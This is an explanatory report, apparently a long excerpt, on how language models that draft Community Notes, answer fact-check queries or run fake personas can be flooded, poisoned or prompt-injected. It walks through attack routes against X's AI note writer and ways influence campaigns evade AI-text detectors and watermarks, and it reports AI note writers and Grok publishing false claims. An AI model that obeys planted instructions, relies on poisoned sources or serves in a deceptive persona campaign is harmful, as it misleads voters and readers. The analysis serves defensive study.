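# Manipulation and poisoning risks when language models write or rank public content at scale

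## Where language models write and rank public content

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Since about 2023, people and companies have also used these models in public settings, where their output reaches readers who never asked for it. The models write social media posts, draft fact-checking notes, answer questions about whether a claim is true, and rank content, which determines what a person sees first. Outsiders have a reason to interfere with each of these uses, because someone who can steer the model, or wear out the people who check it, can spread a falsehood or hide a correction.

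Automated accounts, or bots, were posting machine-written text within a year of ChatGPT's release. In *AI Bots Are Swamping Social Media, Threatening Democracy*, the computer scientist Filippo Menczer recounts how he and his colleagues found more than a thousand such bots promoting cryptocurrency scams on X (formerly Twitter) in mid-2023. The operators had carelessly left ChatGPT's standard refusal message in some posts, which exposed the network. Bot-detection software could not tell these accounts from human ones.

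More recently, language models have begun drafting notes for Community Notes, X's system in which contributors propose short corrections to posts and other contributors rate them. The automated accounts that do this, called AI note writers, propose their notes through X's public interface.

X users can also tag Grok, the platform's chatbot, under a post to ask whether it is true. Grok replies in public, and nobody rates the reply before it appears. Social Media Today's *X Tests Collaborative AI-Powered Community Notes* points out that Grok has given false information about a terrorist attack in France, the Holocaust and Elon Musk, X's owner.

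An LLM ranker is a language model that orders posts, pages or products, or picks the best of several. Examples include a shopping assistant that recommends one kettle out of ten and a search tool that decides which three websites to cite. X uses a small language model to score the trial notes of new AI note writers before it admits them.

### The path of one note

If a post claims that a county's polling places close at 6 p.m. on election day when they close at 8, a reader who doubts it can request a Community Note and suggest a source. Others may ask Grok about it. X treats both as signs of demand for a note, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* by Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run Community Notes at X. As these signs accumulate, the post moves into shorter lists of candidates that X offers to AI note writers. Human contributors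 can write about any post at any time.

A writer, human or AI, then proposes a note giving the correct closing time. According to X's developer documentation, the note can be up to 280 characters and must link to a source. The rating form labels AI-written notes as such. At this stage only contributors can see the note (Mohammadi et al., 2026). They rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can tick reasons for their choice.

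A public algorithm turns the ratings into one of three statuses. Every note starts at Needs More Ratings. It becomes Helpful (in full, "Currently Rated Helpful") if raters who usually disagree find it helpful, and everyone on X then sees it under the post. If the ratings go against the note, it becomes Not Helpful and stays out of public view. The algorithm takes account of how the same people have rated other notes, so a simple majority does not decide the status. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings to become Helpful and about five to become Not Helpful, and its status can change as more ratings arrive.

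A study cited in the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* found that 87.7% of the notes proposed on X between January 2021 and January 2025 remained at the first stage, Needs More Ratings. (Meta funds the Board to review its moderation decisions.) Only 8.3% became Helpful, after an average of 26 hours. So false posts often go uncorrected even when no one attacks the system. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found no note on 93.1% of the false claims it sampled about the November 2026 midterm elections.

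A note can do harm even while it is hidden. In October 2025 an AI note writer proposed a note on an MSNBC video of a "No Kings" protest in Boston, stating that the footage dated from 2017 when it was in fact new. The note never reached Helpful status, so the rating system kept it off the post as designed. But screenshots of the note spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it that he later deleted. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) documented the case.

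### How AI came to write half of the notes

Community Notes began in January 2021 as a pilot with only human writers. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed that both people and models write notes but only people rate them. X adopted that arrangement and announced AI note writers on July 1, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *X Will Deploy AI to Write Community Notes, Expand Fact-Checking* (2025) reported that developers would submit their own AI agents, which would first write practice notes out of public view. X admitted the first AI note writer on September 2.

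By early November 2025, CJR counted eight AI accounts that together wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes shown to the public each day. Indicator's *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* reports an early tally in which the most productive AI account had 174 notes rated Helpful, compared with 105 for the leading human. The AI account had proposed 1,143 notes and the human 443, so about 15% of the AI's notes were rated Helpful, compared with 24% of the human's.

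In February 2026 X added Collaborative Notes, in which a contributor's request prompts an AI to draft a note that other contributors rate and help revise (Engadget, *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*). Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible Community Notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

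X's own Community Notes team is the largest operator of these accounts, although Indicator described the people behind them as a small group of hobbyists and researchers. Miller and colleagues report that the Community Writer, an AI note writer the team built, produced 52% of the notes that reached Helpful status between June 2 and June 29, 2026. The team runs the Community Writer under several accounts, so counting accounts makes the field look more varied than it is. A flaw in this system, or a successful attack on it, could affect about half of the corrections that X users see.

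The same team found that the daily number of Helpful notes grew by 86% between the start of September 2025 and late September 2026. They describe AI writing as an addition to human work, and in June no human had proposed a note for 42% of the posts with a Helpful note. AI writing probably also replaced some human work. If the Community Writer's share was the same in September as in June, all other writers together were producing about a tenth fewer Helpful notes than before AI writing began.

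### Similar programs at Meta and TikTok

Meta announced its own Community Notes in January 2025 and ended professional fact-checking in the United States. It built the system on X's published algorithm, and in September 2026 it began tests in 16 Latin American countries. The program is much smaller than X's. Meta published about 900 notes in the first six months of the US rollout, according to The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match*. On X, nearly 61,000 notes reached Helpful status between the time AI writers arrived and Indicator's count in May.

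TikTok's version, Footnotes, also attaches a comment to a video only if people who have expressed differing opinions in the past rate the comment helpful (Indicator, *I reviewed 100 of TikTok's Footnotes so you don't have to*).

Neither Meta nor TikTok has announced a way for AI writers to contribute, like the one X offers. As of September 2026, Meta's *Community Notes* rules open the program to adults whose accounts are at least six months old and to Facebook Pages, which businesses and organizations run. The rules do not mention AI writers, and they neither allow nor forbid pasting in a chatbot's draft. TikTok requires contributors to be adults with more than six months on the platform and a clean record, according to Search Engine Journal. These conditions slow down anyone trying to create accounts in bulk, but they cannot show who or what wrote the text.

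### What goes into a model's answer

A model that answers a question about a post, or drafts a note on it, works from four kinds of input. The first is the operator's instructions, which might tell the model to write briefly and neutrally and to decline if the post is not misleading. The second is the post itself, along with any images, video or suggestions from users.

Web pages are the third input. In the polling example, the model generates a search query, such as the name of the county and "polling hours". Ordinary software runs the search and passes the text of the results back to the model, which can request another search or open a particular page. The fourth input is what the model learned in training, before anyone wrote the post. Training shapes which query the model produces, which sources it favors and how it words the result. The model generates its answer from these inputs,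 a few letters or a word at a time.

A model can retrieve only the pages it can reach, and these may not be the best ones. Renée DiResta, a researcher of election rumors, built an AI note writer for the 2026 midterms and described it in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, published in Agents of Influence. She found that state and local government sites frequently block automated visitors, so her bot often had to wait until a journalist or fact-checker had published the same information elsewhere. For example, a county election office may post the correct poll closing time on a site that the model can't retrieve.

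Out-of-date training data can also mislead a model. CJR found that one AI note writer wrote that an event in September 2025 happened after Donald Trump's presidency ended "in January 2021", although Trump was in his second term by then. Raters kept the note from being published.

The model receives instructions, posts and web pages as one long sequence of text. Developers train their models to give the operator's instructions priority over anything in a web page, but this is learned behavior and can fail.

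### Who attacks, and how

Platforms most often name governments as the attackers. X reported a network of 200,000 suspected inauthentic Chinese accounts, 200 of which had posted cartoons and text against AI data centers in the United States, according to Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm*. X published some sample posts but no list of the accounts, so outsiders cannot fully check the attribution. The Oversight Board also warns that armed groups and their supporters may try to get a note to confirm their propaganda in wartime.

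Political campaigners can openly ask real people to influence ratings. In a case from CJR's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors*, a note refuting a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy reached Helpful status within about three hours. The poster of the claim then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful. About a day later, it had dropped back to Needs More Ratings. The timing is consistent with the subscribers having caused the change, but does not prove it.

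Sellers may be the largest group. X removed about 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to automate replies, and its head of product, Nikita Bier, said most of them were trying to attract paid promotion from AI companies. According to Straight Arrow's *Bots took over the internet*, he also said 99.99% of spam on X had an economic motive, but he didn't explain how he reached that figure.

The platform's operator also belongs on the list. X controls Grok, the scoring algorithm and the largest AI note writer, and Musk has spoken of working to make Grok "less woke". X promises on its help page that its staff cannot edit notes. It also publishes the algorithm and the rating data, so outsiders can audit how a note got its status, but they have no comparable way to check how X trains Grok.

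These attackers have different goals. A seller usually wants to promote something, while the people behind the Telegram campaign wanted to suppress a correction. Others may want to discredit a true report, and the mistaken note on the Boston video had that effect without any known attacker. An attacker could also exhaust the checkers. Li and colleagues warned before the launch that models could propose more notes than volunteers can rate.

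An attacker can influence the system through the wording of a post, the pages a model retrieves, the data it learns from, or the ratings that determine what people see. The false closing time can illustrate each of the four recurring types of attack.

Flooding means producing so much content that it distorts apparent opinion or exhausts those who must check it. Thousands of automated accounts might each falsely say, in different words, that the polls close at 6 p.m. The claim would look like common knowledge to readers, and contributors would have thousands of posts to correct. Flooding can work even if no fact-checking model makes a mistake.

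Evidence poisoning means planting documents so that a model retrieves and relies on them when it answers. An attacker might publish the false hours on a website that looks like a local newspaper. If the county's own site blocks bots, the fake newspaper may be the most relevant page the model finds. The model then follows its operator's instructions but bases its answer on bad evidence.

Training poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants material in the data or feedback used to train a model. The damage can then appear in answers to many later questions. For example, a group of raters might spend months marking notes as helpful whenever the notes cite that same fake newspaper. A model trained on those ratings could come to favor the newspaper as a source, even on subjects unrelated to elections.

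Prompt injection is text placed in content a model reads so that the model will treat it as an instruction. For example, a web page about the county might include a line, invisible to human visitors, instructing any AI system to report the 6 p.m. claim as accurate. The attack works only if the model follows that line as though the model's operator had written it. Because the page need not contain any false evidence about polling hours, a defense that checks whether sources are truthful can miss the attack.

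## Flooding a platform with AI-written posts

An attacker who wants voters to believe that the polls close at 6 p.m. first needs accounts. Some attackers register new accounts in bulk, while others buy old ones that already have followers.

Each account then gets a persona, a short description of a character for the language model to play. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) describes eight personas written from a template that set the character's politics, manner, tone and readiness to agree with others. One was far right, aggressive and sarcastic, and another was moderate, empathetic and encouraging. A model does not remember its earlier posts by itself, so ordinary software stores what each account has written and whom it has talked to, and gives the model this history before each new post.

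A language model can now write posts that make the same claim in different words. To spread the claim that polls close at six, for example, one account might complain that people with jobs can't get there in time, while another thanks a poll worker for the reminder. A person or a program decides when each account posts and which accounts repost or answer one another.

The attacker can also adjust the campaign based on how its audience responds. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*. Every five rounds, ten AI-run campaign accounts received figures on how their recent posts had done, and each suggested three changes. Another model combined the suggestions into a list of five and sent it to all ten. The accounts arrived at tactics familiar to human campaigners, such as boosting posts that were already popular and agreeing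 on key phrases.

### Cost, variety and conversation

Older campaigns needed a large staff. Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 people who published almost 1,000 items a week at the height of its operation around the 2016 US election, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025).

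The same researchers compared prices for writing fake news articles, one part of such an operation. A commercial service charged about $15 per article, by a 2017 estimate, so ten articles a day would cost about $4,500 a month. The researchers estimated that generating a month's worth would cost $0.30 with Google's Gemini, or $9 with Meta's Llama 3 on a rented machine. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) made an early argument that AI would open this kind of campaign to people with less money or skill, and the price gap is consistent with that. But the figures cover only text, and an attacker still has to pay for accounts and the work of keeping them active.

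An attacker can also run a model on their own computer, where no provider can monitor it or cut it off. Olejnik used four small models on ordinary hardware to write 11,520 replies to discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion.

Models also make repeated messages harder to detect. Many campaigns used to copy one message across hundreds of accounts, a tactic known as copypasta. Repetition makes a claim seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect, but identical posts are easy to spot. Some campaigns used software to swap words by fixed rules, but readers could spot the pattern once they saw several versions. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* considers how AI can keep the repetition while changing the wording each time.

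Older bots were also poor at conversation. Olejnik's models could argue back, at least for one turn. In half of the tests, the model had to answer the comment that had persuaded the original poster. In those tests, the personas stuck more firmly to their ideology and produced extreme content more often. But one of the four models also did all the grading, and no person checked its scores. The study measured whether a persona stayed in character and did not test whether it convinced anyone.

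Readers often can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote a post. Williams and colleagues showed people election disinformation written by 13 models and by humans. People judged Llama 3's text to be human 62% of the time and Gemini's 59% of the time, both higher than the average for text that humans had written. The models were less convincing when writing about local voting details, such as a changed voting date in one area. People judged that text to be human 44% of the time on average across the 13 models, and even the two best models did not beat the human writers. All the models were released by April 2024, and the newer ones generally did better, so current models would probably do better still.

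### From volume to swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026) that the larger danger is AI accounts that work together. They define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents with lasting identities and memory. The agents pursue a common goal in different voices, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms.

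They argue that people form opinions by looking to what others around them seem to think, often more than to evidence. A crowd's judgment can be better than an expert's, but only if its members judge independently. A swarm could place the same idea in many communities, in each community's own style, so that it seems to come from unconnected people. Readers would then overestimate the idea's support, and some would repeat it.

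The weakest part of the argument is the claim that cheaper production will lead to greater influence. The Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to its posts. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues see this as a sign of how much human labor limited earlier campaigns. It could equally mean that the hard parts were getting attention and changing minds, and cheap text solves neither. The researchers do present the harms as conditional, expecting them mainly on platforms that reward engagement and have little information about where content comes from.

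Much of what people call a swarm would not meet the definition. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a study of the risks in Africa, point out that a large volume of AI-written political posts is not a swarm by itself. Neither is a set of fake accounts that repost central messages on a schedule. They sort campaigns into four levels:

1. People use a model to write, translate or vary their messages. For example, one person asks a chatbot for 500 versions of the false closing time.
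2. Many accounts keep separate identities and push the same line, but people still direct them.
3. AI agents change their messages or targets in response to reactions, with less supervision. They might discover that parents' groups repost the closing time most and concentrate on those.
4. The agents also revise their intermediate goals. They might drop the closing time and start attacking the county clerk who keeps correcting it.

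The researchers treat the fourth level as speculative. As of October 2026, they describe fully autonomous swarms as "not yet proven to be widely deployed". They expect mixed operations to come first, in which models produce posts in volume, with people providing judgment, local knowledge and trusted accounts.

### Simulated campaigns

Because full swarms are hard to find on real platforms, researchers have simulated them. Orlando and colleagues put their ten campaign accounts on a small artificial platform with 40 ordinary users, also played by language models. They based the ordinary users on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election, half of them sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed. The campaign accounts had to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag over 50 rounds.

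The researchers varied how much the campaign accounts knew. In the first setup, the accounts shared only a goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were, and in the third, they held the planning sessions described above. Knowing their teammates produced most of the effect on reposts. The share of the accounts' reposts that went to fellow campaign accounts rose from 82% in the first setup to 96% in the second, and was 94% with planning. Ordinary users reposted each campaign post an average of 0.75 times in the first setup, 1.02 times in the second and 1.19 times in the third. Ordinary users did not comment more, and the campaign did not reach a more varied audience.

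An attacker might therefore get most of the benefit of coordination by giving each model a list of allies. But the evidence is thin, because the researchers ran each setup only three times and campaign accounts made up a fifth of the population, far more than an attacker could expect on a large platform. Simulated users could also use the hashtag without agreeing with the campaign.

Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, built a much larger simulation, with 10,000 ordinary users, called civilians, and 1,000 campaign accounts. The campaign had ten phases, including studying the population, designing a story, spreading it and adapting to the results. A manager program gave the campaign accounts private advice but could not post. The researchers ran each experiment 13 times with the campaign and 13 times without it, using the same civilians for both runs in each pair.

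Each civilian had a score from 0 to 10 for a belief, such as trust in public institutions. When a civilian encountered a post, a language model judged whether it was relevant, which way it pushed and how persuasive it was. A fixed rule then changed the score:

change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × the civilian's openness to change × repetition weight × rate for the topic × direction × the judge's confidence

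The repetition weight shrinks each time a civilian sees the same item again. Lift, the measure of success, is the average change in belief with the campaign minus the average change without it.

One campaign raised trust in Russia by 0.130 and support for eating insects by 0.132. Another lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336. All three effects were statistically significant, but they amount to between 1.3% and 3.4% of the scale. In this world, one account in eleven belonged to the campaign, and about half of the civilians interacted with at least one campaign account.

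These numbers don't estimate how many real people a campaign would persuade, as Olejnik and colleagues acknowledge. The simulation changes beliefs by rule when a persuasive post comes from a trusted source, so it can't test whether such posts change real people's beliefs. The same posts would have produced a larger or smaller lift with a different rate for each topic. The simulation is more useful for following how a message travels. For example, beliefs about public institutions changed most while the campaign was amplifying its posts, and beliefs about Russia and insects changed most while it was first publishing them. Defenders can also use simulated campaigns to test a detector before a real campaign begins.

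### Documented campaigns

DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as a Washington news outlet, is a rare example of a real campaign that can be studied before and after it adopted AI. Under the names of invented journalists, the site mixed a few made-up stories about Ukraine into a steady flow of ordinary news, which made it look genuine. One false story, that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, spread to tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress.

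Until September 2023, the site mostly copied articles word for word from other outlets. Its operators then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them. The date is clear because the model's notes and parts of its instructions were accidentally left in published articles. Some notes described the article as taking a cynical tone toward NATO or favoring Republicans. The operators also used AI to score articles for importance, probably to choose which ones to rewrite.

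Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, collected 22,889 of the site's articles. After the switch to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles per day as in its busier period before the switch, and covered a wider range of topics. The researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the switch. Both sets moved readers toward the article's main claim, with no significant difference between them, and readers found the site equally credible.

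The study shows that AI let a working propaganda operation publish more without losing quality. It can't rule out that the operators made other changes at the same time, such as hiring more staff. The survey measured respondents' agreement immediately after they read an article the researchers had supplied, whereas a real site must first attract readers. DC Weekly published articles, so it is evidence about the first of the four levels, not about personas that converse. The operation continued after it was exposed and soon set up similar sites under other names.

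There is less evidence about AI accounts that talk to people. Olejnik cites a field report from ChangeMyView in which AI-written comments could persuade better than human ones, especially when tailored to the reader. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues mention a pro-government network in Rwanda that used AI on X. The 42,000 accounts that X removed for automated replies also talked to people, though X says most were trying to make money.

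Coordinated accounts had little influence on how 49,331 posts about the 2019 British election spread through Twitter, according to *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026). The researchers compared the reposts these accounts set off with the most that the same number of accounts could have set off from the best positions in the network.

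The researchers got a different result for 19 networks from state-backed campaigns. In a model of how posts spread, some of those campaigns reached at least as many users as the best-connected accounts did, because of their position in the network. The data predate AI posting, so they show the effect of a campaign's position but not what AI adds. They suggest that thousands of new accounts without followers would achieve little until real users shared their posts or the platform's ranking algorithm promoted them.

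### Effects on search, ranking and fact-checking

A flood of AI-written posts can distort automated systems even if few people read them. Platforms commonly use likes, reposts and replies to decide what to show, and fake accounts can supply all of these. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which planted comments and fake sharing patterns misled software that detects false news. Such software often considers how people react to a story as well as the story itself, so an attacker can mislead it without changing the story's text.

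AI-written posts can also reach a model through search results. A model that searches for posts about polling hours may find hundreds that give the closing time as 6 p.m. and a handful that give it as 8 p.m., and the text may not show that one person produced the hundreds. A later section covers whole web pages that attackers plant for models to find.

On X, a flood could also create false demand for notes. Fake accounts that met X's conditions for requesting notes could request them on accurate posts, or ask Grok about those posts, and so direct AI note writers to them. Raters would still have to approve any false note before X displayed it, but the requests would draw attention away from misleading posts and could lead to more proposed notes than raters can check.

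### Detectors of AI-written text

The most direct defense is software that estimates whether a machine wrote a post. OpenAI once offered such a tool but withdrew it because it was unreliable. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues tried to improve detection by training detectors on harder examples in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026). They took discussions from Reddit and Telegram in 17 languages and had models imitate 6,326 real users. For each real message, a model wrote what that user might have said at the same point in the conversation.

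The researchers tested their detectors on new messages of the same kind and on real Twitter bots from 2023. They scored each detector by AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen AI text as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. To score a whole account, they averaged the scores of all its messages.

| Detector | One message, imitated users | One message, real bots | Whole account, imitated users | Whole account, real bots |
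|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on the imitations (RoBERTa) | 0.969 | 0.714 | 0.993 | 0.972 |
| Hand-picked features of style, trained on the imitations | 0.858 | 0.602 | 0.960 | 0.907 |
| Binoculars, which needs no training | 0.665 | 0.550 | 0.754 | 0.688 |

A single post from a real bot is therefore hard to judge, even for a detector that does very well on its own kind of test. Whole accounts are much easier to judge because many weak clues add up across their posts. Another of the trained detectors scored 0.989 on real bot accounts, and about 0.97 with only 20 messages from each.

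However, the real bots were easy to detect. Researchers had found them through telltale signs, such as the ChatGPT refusal messages that the cryptocurrency bots posted, and the bots used models from 2023. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that their detectors may struggle against today's bots.

A platform also can't work out from an AUC alone how many people it would wrongly accuse, because that depends on where it sets the threshold and how common bots are. If 5% of a million accounts are bots, a detector that catches 95% of the bots and wrongly flags 2% of the people would flag 47,500 bots and 19,000 people. More than a quarter of the flagged accounts would then belong to real users. The researchers advise against automatic bans and want a person to review any punishment.

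An attacker could make detection less likely by using a strong model, keeping posts short and retiring each account before it has written much. The best detector scored 0.990 on messages of more than 150 characters but 0.920 on those under 50. It did slightly worse against a large model than against a small one, and worse still when the model had seen the imitated user's past conversations. It also scored only 0.733 in Chinese, compared with at least 0.93 in each of the other 16 languages. A false poll closing time only has to circulate until the polls close, so accounts with five posts each might be enough.

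Even a perfect detector of AI text would often fail to separate honest posts from deceptive ones. It would flag an honest post that someone translated with a model and miss the false closing time if a person typed it out.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. For example, the developer can make the model slightly favor a secret list of words, and software with the list can check whether a text contains more of those words than expected by chance. If a company watermarks its chatbot's output, the company could help a platform find accounts that post that output unchanged.

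An attacker who runs an open model can leave the watermark out, and Olejnik's experiment shows that small open models can keep up a persona. Rephrasing a watermarked text with a second model can also weaken the watermark. Short posts contain too few words for a watermark to stand out. Trokhymovych and colleagues list watermarking among current detection methods and report that almost all of these methods do poorly on short text, although they did not test watermarks. Watermarks are therefore most likely to catch careless users and ordinary spam.

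### Detecting coordination

A platform can look for accounts that behave too much alike instead of trying to determine who wrote each post. A typical method compares every pair of accounts, for instance by which posts they share, and links the most similar ones. It then treats clusters of linked accounts as suspect. For the British election data, researchers kept only accounts linked by the top 1% of similarity scores.

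This approach works whether or not the posts are true, and it can catch human troll farms as well as bots. Varying the wording doesn't protect accounts that keep reposting the same things. In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, campaign accounts' reposts overlapped by 0.28 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.11 for ordinary users. The campaign accounts' original posts were also closer in meaning, with a similarity of about 0.9 compared with about 0.6. Existing methods could probably detect this coordination, but nobody had told the AI agents to hide it.

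Similar behavior is not proof of a fake campaign, since fans and protesters also share the same posts at the same time. Di Marco and colleagues stress that the British data could not show whether the coordinated accounts were authentic. A cutoff such as the top 1% will always flag some accounts, even on a platform with no campaign. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues recommend constant monitoring for coordination but give no error rates for it.

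The researchers also expect attackers to adapt by training swarms to copy the statistical patterns of real grassroots movements. An attacker could vary posting times, have accounts share unrelated content and stop them from reposting each other. But mutual reposting helps make a campaign look popular, and each step that makes the accounts harder to link also makes them less effective as a group. The researchers therefore describe the aim of detection as making attacks harder rather than preventing them entirely.

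Olejnik also suggests that an account whose tone never changes may be automated, because a person's tone varies with mood and subject, while his AI personas stayed remarkably stable. He did not measure how often this test would wrongly flag real people, and an attacker could respond by varying the personas' tone.

### Identity checks and rate limits

Since text is now almost free, accounts have become one of the main things an attacker must pay for. Platforms can raise the attacker's costs by limiting how much each account may post. An attacker who wants to publish 10,000 posts a day needs 200 accounts if the daily limit is 50 posts per account, and 2,000 accounts if the limit is five. Low limits also burden people who post a lot for good reasons, such as journalists during an election. And when an attacker spreads posts across more accounts, a text detector has less text from each account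 to analyze, so rate limits partly undermine detection.

How well per-account rate limits work depends on how hard it is to get another account. A phone check requires a working number for each account. This stops the cheapest bulk registration, but attackers can rent numbers or buy accounts that have already passed the check. It can also shut out people who share a phone or don't want to give a platform their number.

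Stronger checks require proof that a real person is behind the account. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues consider this one of the most promising ways to make mass manipulation expensive, but not a cure. Millions of people lack identity documents, and face or fingerprint scans put privacy at risk. Dissidents and whistleblowers may be unable to speak safely under their real names. The researchers suggest letting people verify themselves and still post anonymously, with repeat checks to catch stolen accounts. They do not estimate how many fake accounts would get through or how many people the checks would exclude.

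They also propose a symbolic subscription fee. At $1 a month, 1,000 accounts would cost $1,000, which is over 3,000 times the $0.30 that Williams and colleagues estimated for generating a month of articles with Gemini. A government could easily afford that, but it would put a scammer who earns a few cents per account out of business. If X is right that nearly all of its spam has an economic motive, a small fee could remove a large share of it.

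Identity checks are weakest against the mixed campaigns that Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect to see first. If real supporters post AI-written messages from their own accounts, each can pass a phone check, show a passport and pay the fee. A platform would then have to detect the campaign from how the accounts act together, but real supporters who coordinate look much like any other political movement.

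## How an AI note writer works and where outsiders can steer it

The Community Writer is the easiest AI note writer to examine because X's Community Notes team has published both its code and a detailed description. Miller and colleagues describe the system as it ran from June 2 to June 29, 2026, while they paused all updates to measure it. Software collects candidate posts, and a small model picks the promising ones. Two language models then research the posts and draft notes, and filters remove the weaker drafts. After a note goes to raters, another model monitors the early ratings and deletes the note if it seems to be failing.

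Outsiders supply some of the input at nearly every stage. The documented failures of AI note writers so far are errors rather than attacks, so the ways outsiders could steer the Community Writer are inferred from its published design.

### How posts reach the writer

X's public interface offers AI note writers four lists of candidate posts, called feeds. In June the smallest feed, Small, took in 428 posts a day, and the largest, XXL, took in 24,389. A post needs several explicit note requests to reach Small, but a single implicit signal, such as a reply asking Grok whether the post is true, can put it in XXL. Indicator cites research that counted 447,083 posts tagging Grok for a fact-check between March and September 2025.

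Posts reach the XXL feed much sooner than the Small feed. A tenth of XXL posts arrived within nine minutes of publication, while the median post in the Small feed was ten hours old. A false poll closing time that started to circulate on election afternoon would probably reach the Small feed after the polls had closed.

The Community Writer then applies the Notable Post Model, a small neural network that predicts whether a post will end up with a Helpful note. Its inputs are the post's text, age and language, its numbers of views, likes and reposts, and the author's followers and history of notes. The team trained it on the outcomes of earlier posts from the same feeds. For the Small feed, the team switches this model off and lets every post through.

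| Feed | Posts in 28 days | Passed the selection model | Had a draft note | Had a note submitted | Got a Helpful note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 11,995 | 11,995 | 6,938 | 1,969 | 206 |
| Large | 64,627 | 55,840 | 41,922 | 12,496 | 988 |
| XL | 181,702 | 98,858 | 69,857 | 14,124 | 1,361 |
| XXL | 682,889 | 116,649 | 76,787 | 8,981 | 946 |

An attacker who wanted a false note on a county's accurate post about its polling hours could use fake requests to move the post into the Small feed, where it would skip the selection model and go to the front of the queue. One hundred such posts a day would make up about a fifth of that feed. The fake requests would also help the note pass the later filters, because the team made one filter more lenient when more users want a note.

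The main safeguard is the requester's track record. According to X's *Request a Note*, a guide from the feature's pilot phase, only accounts with a verified phone number can request notes, and each starts with five requests a day. The limit rises if the requests lead to helpful notes and falls if people don't think the posts needed one. X also uses requesters' records when it assigns posts to feeds, so a batch of new accounts should have little influence. An attacker could spend a few weeks building a good record by requesting notes on obvious fakes.

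During the pilot, experienced human writers saw an alert if a post had at least five requests and at least one for every 25,000 views. A post with a million views needed 40 requests, but a local post with 20,000 views needed only five. Posts about election details for one county would often have audiences that small, so an attacker could trigger an alert with five requests.

An attacker might instead want a false post to go unnoticed. The selection model drops posts that few people have seen, because notes on them are unlikely to get the ten or so ratings needed for Helpful status. This saves raters' time, but it also helps an attacker who uses thousands of small accounts to repeat the false closing time to a few readers each. Even the XXL feed covered posts with only 8.1% of all views on X, and the selection model cut that to 5.8%. *Request a Note* (2025), a study of the request feature,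 points out that human writers can choose any post, whether or not they see a request for it, so they can fill some of the gap.

### What the two writing models read

Each selected post goes to two language models, Grok 4.20 and CN Grok. Grok 4.20 is a general-purpose model with a long prompt that explains how to judge whether the post is misleading and whether the error matters, and how to word a correction. The team trained CN Grok specifically to research and write Community Notes, so its prompt is short. Both models can search the web and X, open web pages and images, and view X posts, user profiles and videos. Either model can decline to write a note.

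Each model produces up to three drafts, and a small scoring model picks each one's best. If a draft from each model passes the filters, the Community Writer submits CN Grok's draft. On a random 10% of posts, it could also submit the other model's draft.

People who request a note can suggest a source by linking to another X post. The system puts a list of the top suggestions into CN Grok's prompt. This is probably the most direct way for an outsider to put material in front of the writer. Several accounts could request a note on the county's accurate post and all link to the same doctored photo of a polling-place sign that gives the closing time as 6 p.m. Unlike someone planting a web page, they would not have to get the photo to the top of any search results.

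The linked post could also contain a prompt injection. But a suggested source does not determine what CN Grok writes, because the model can search for other evidence. The county's own page or a local news story might expose the photo. Miller and colleagues describe the list only as part of CN Grok's prompt, so Grok 4.20 would have to find the photo on its own.

An attacker can also exploit searches of X, though less reliably. Flooding the platform with posts that give the false closing time makes a model more likely to find it, but the attacker can't be sure which posts the search will return.

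If the system first handles a post within 45 minutes of publication, it can wait another 45 minutes and try again. The team added this delay to give users time to request a note and suggest sources, but an attacker's accounts can use that time too. In June, second attempts led to notes on 1,117 posts, 58 of which got a Helpful note.

### The filters before submission

Most drafts never reach raters. Among posts with a draft, the Community Writer submitted a note for 28% of those in the Small feed and 12% of those in the XXL feed.

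The Helpfulness Rejector, another customized version of Grok, removes many weak drafts by predicting whether raters will find a note helpful. The system runs it five times on each draft. It has the same search tools as the writers, so it may catch a claim that one of them got wrong. But they are all Grok models that can search the same web and X posts, so false evidence that misleads one of them may well mislead the others.

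A second filter, the Recent Context Rejector, is meant to stop the system from repeating mistakes. Its prompt contains the Community Writer's 100 most recent Helpful notes and the 100 most recent notes that became Not Helpful or were deleted because of their ratings. The model compares the new draft with both lists.

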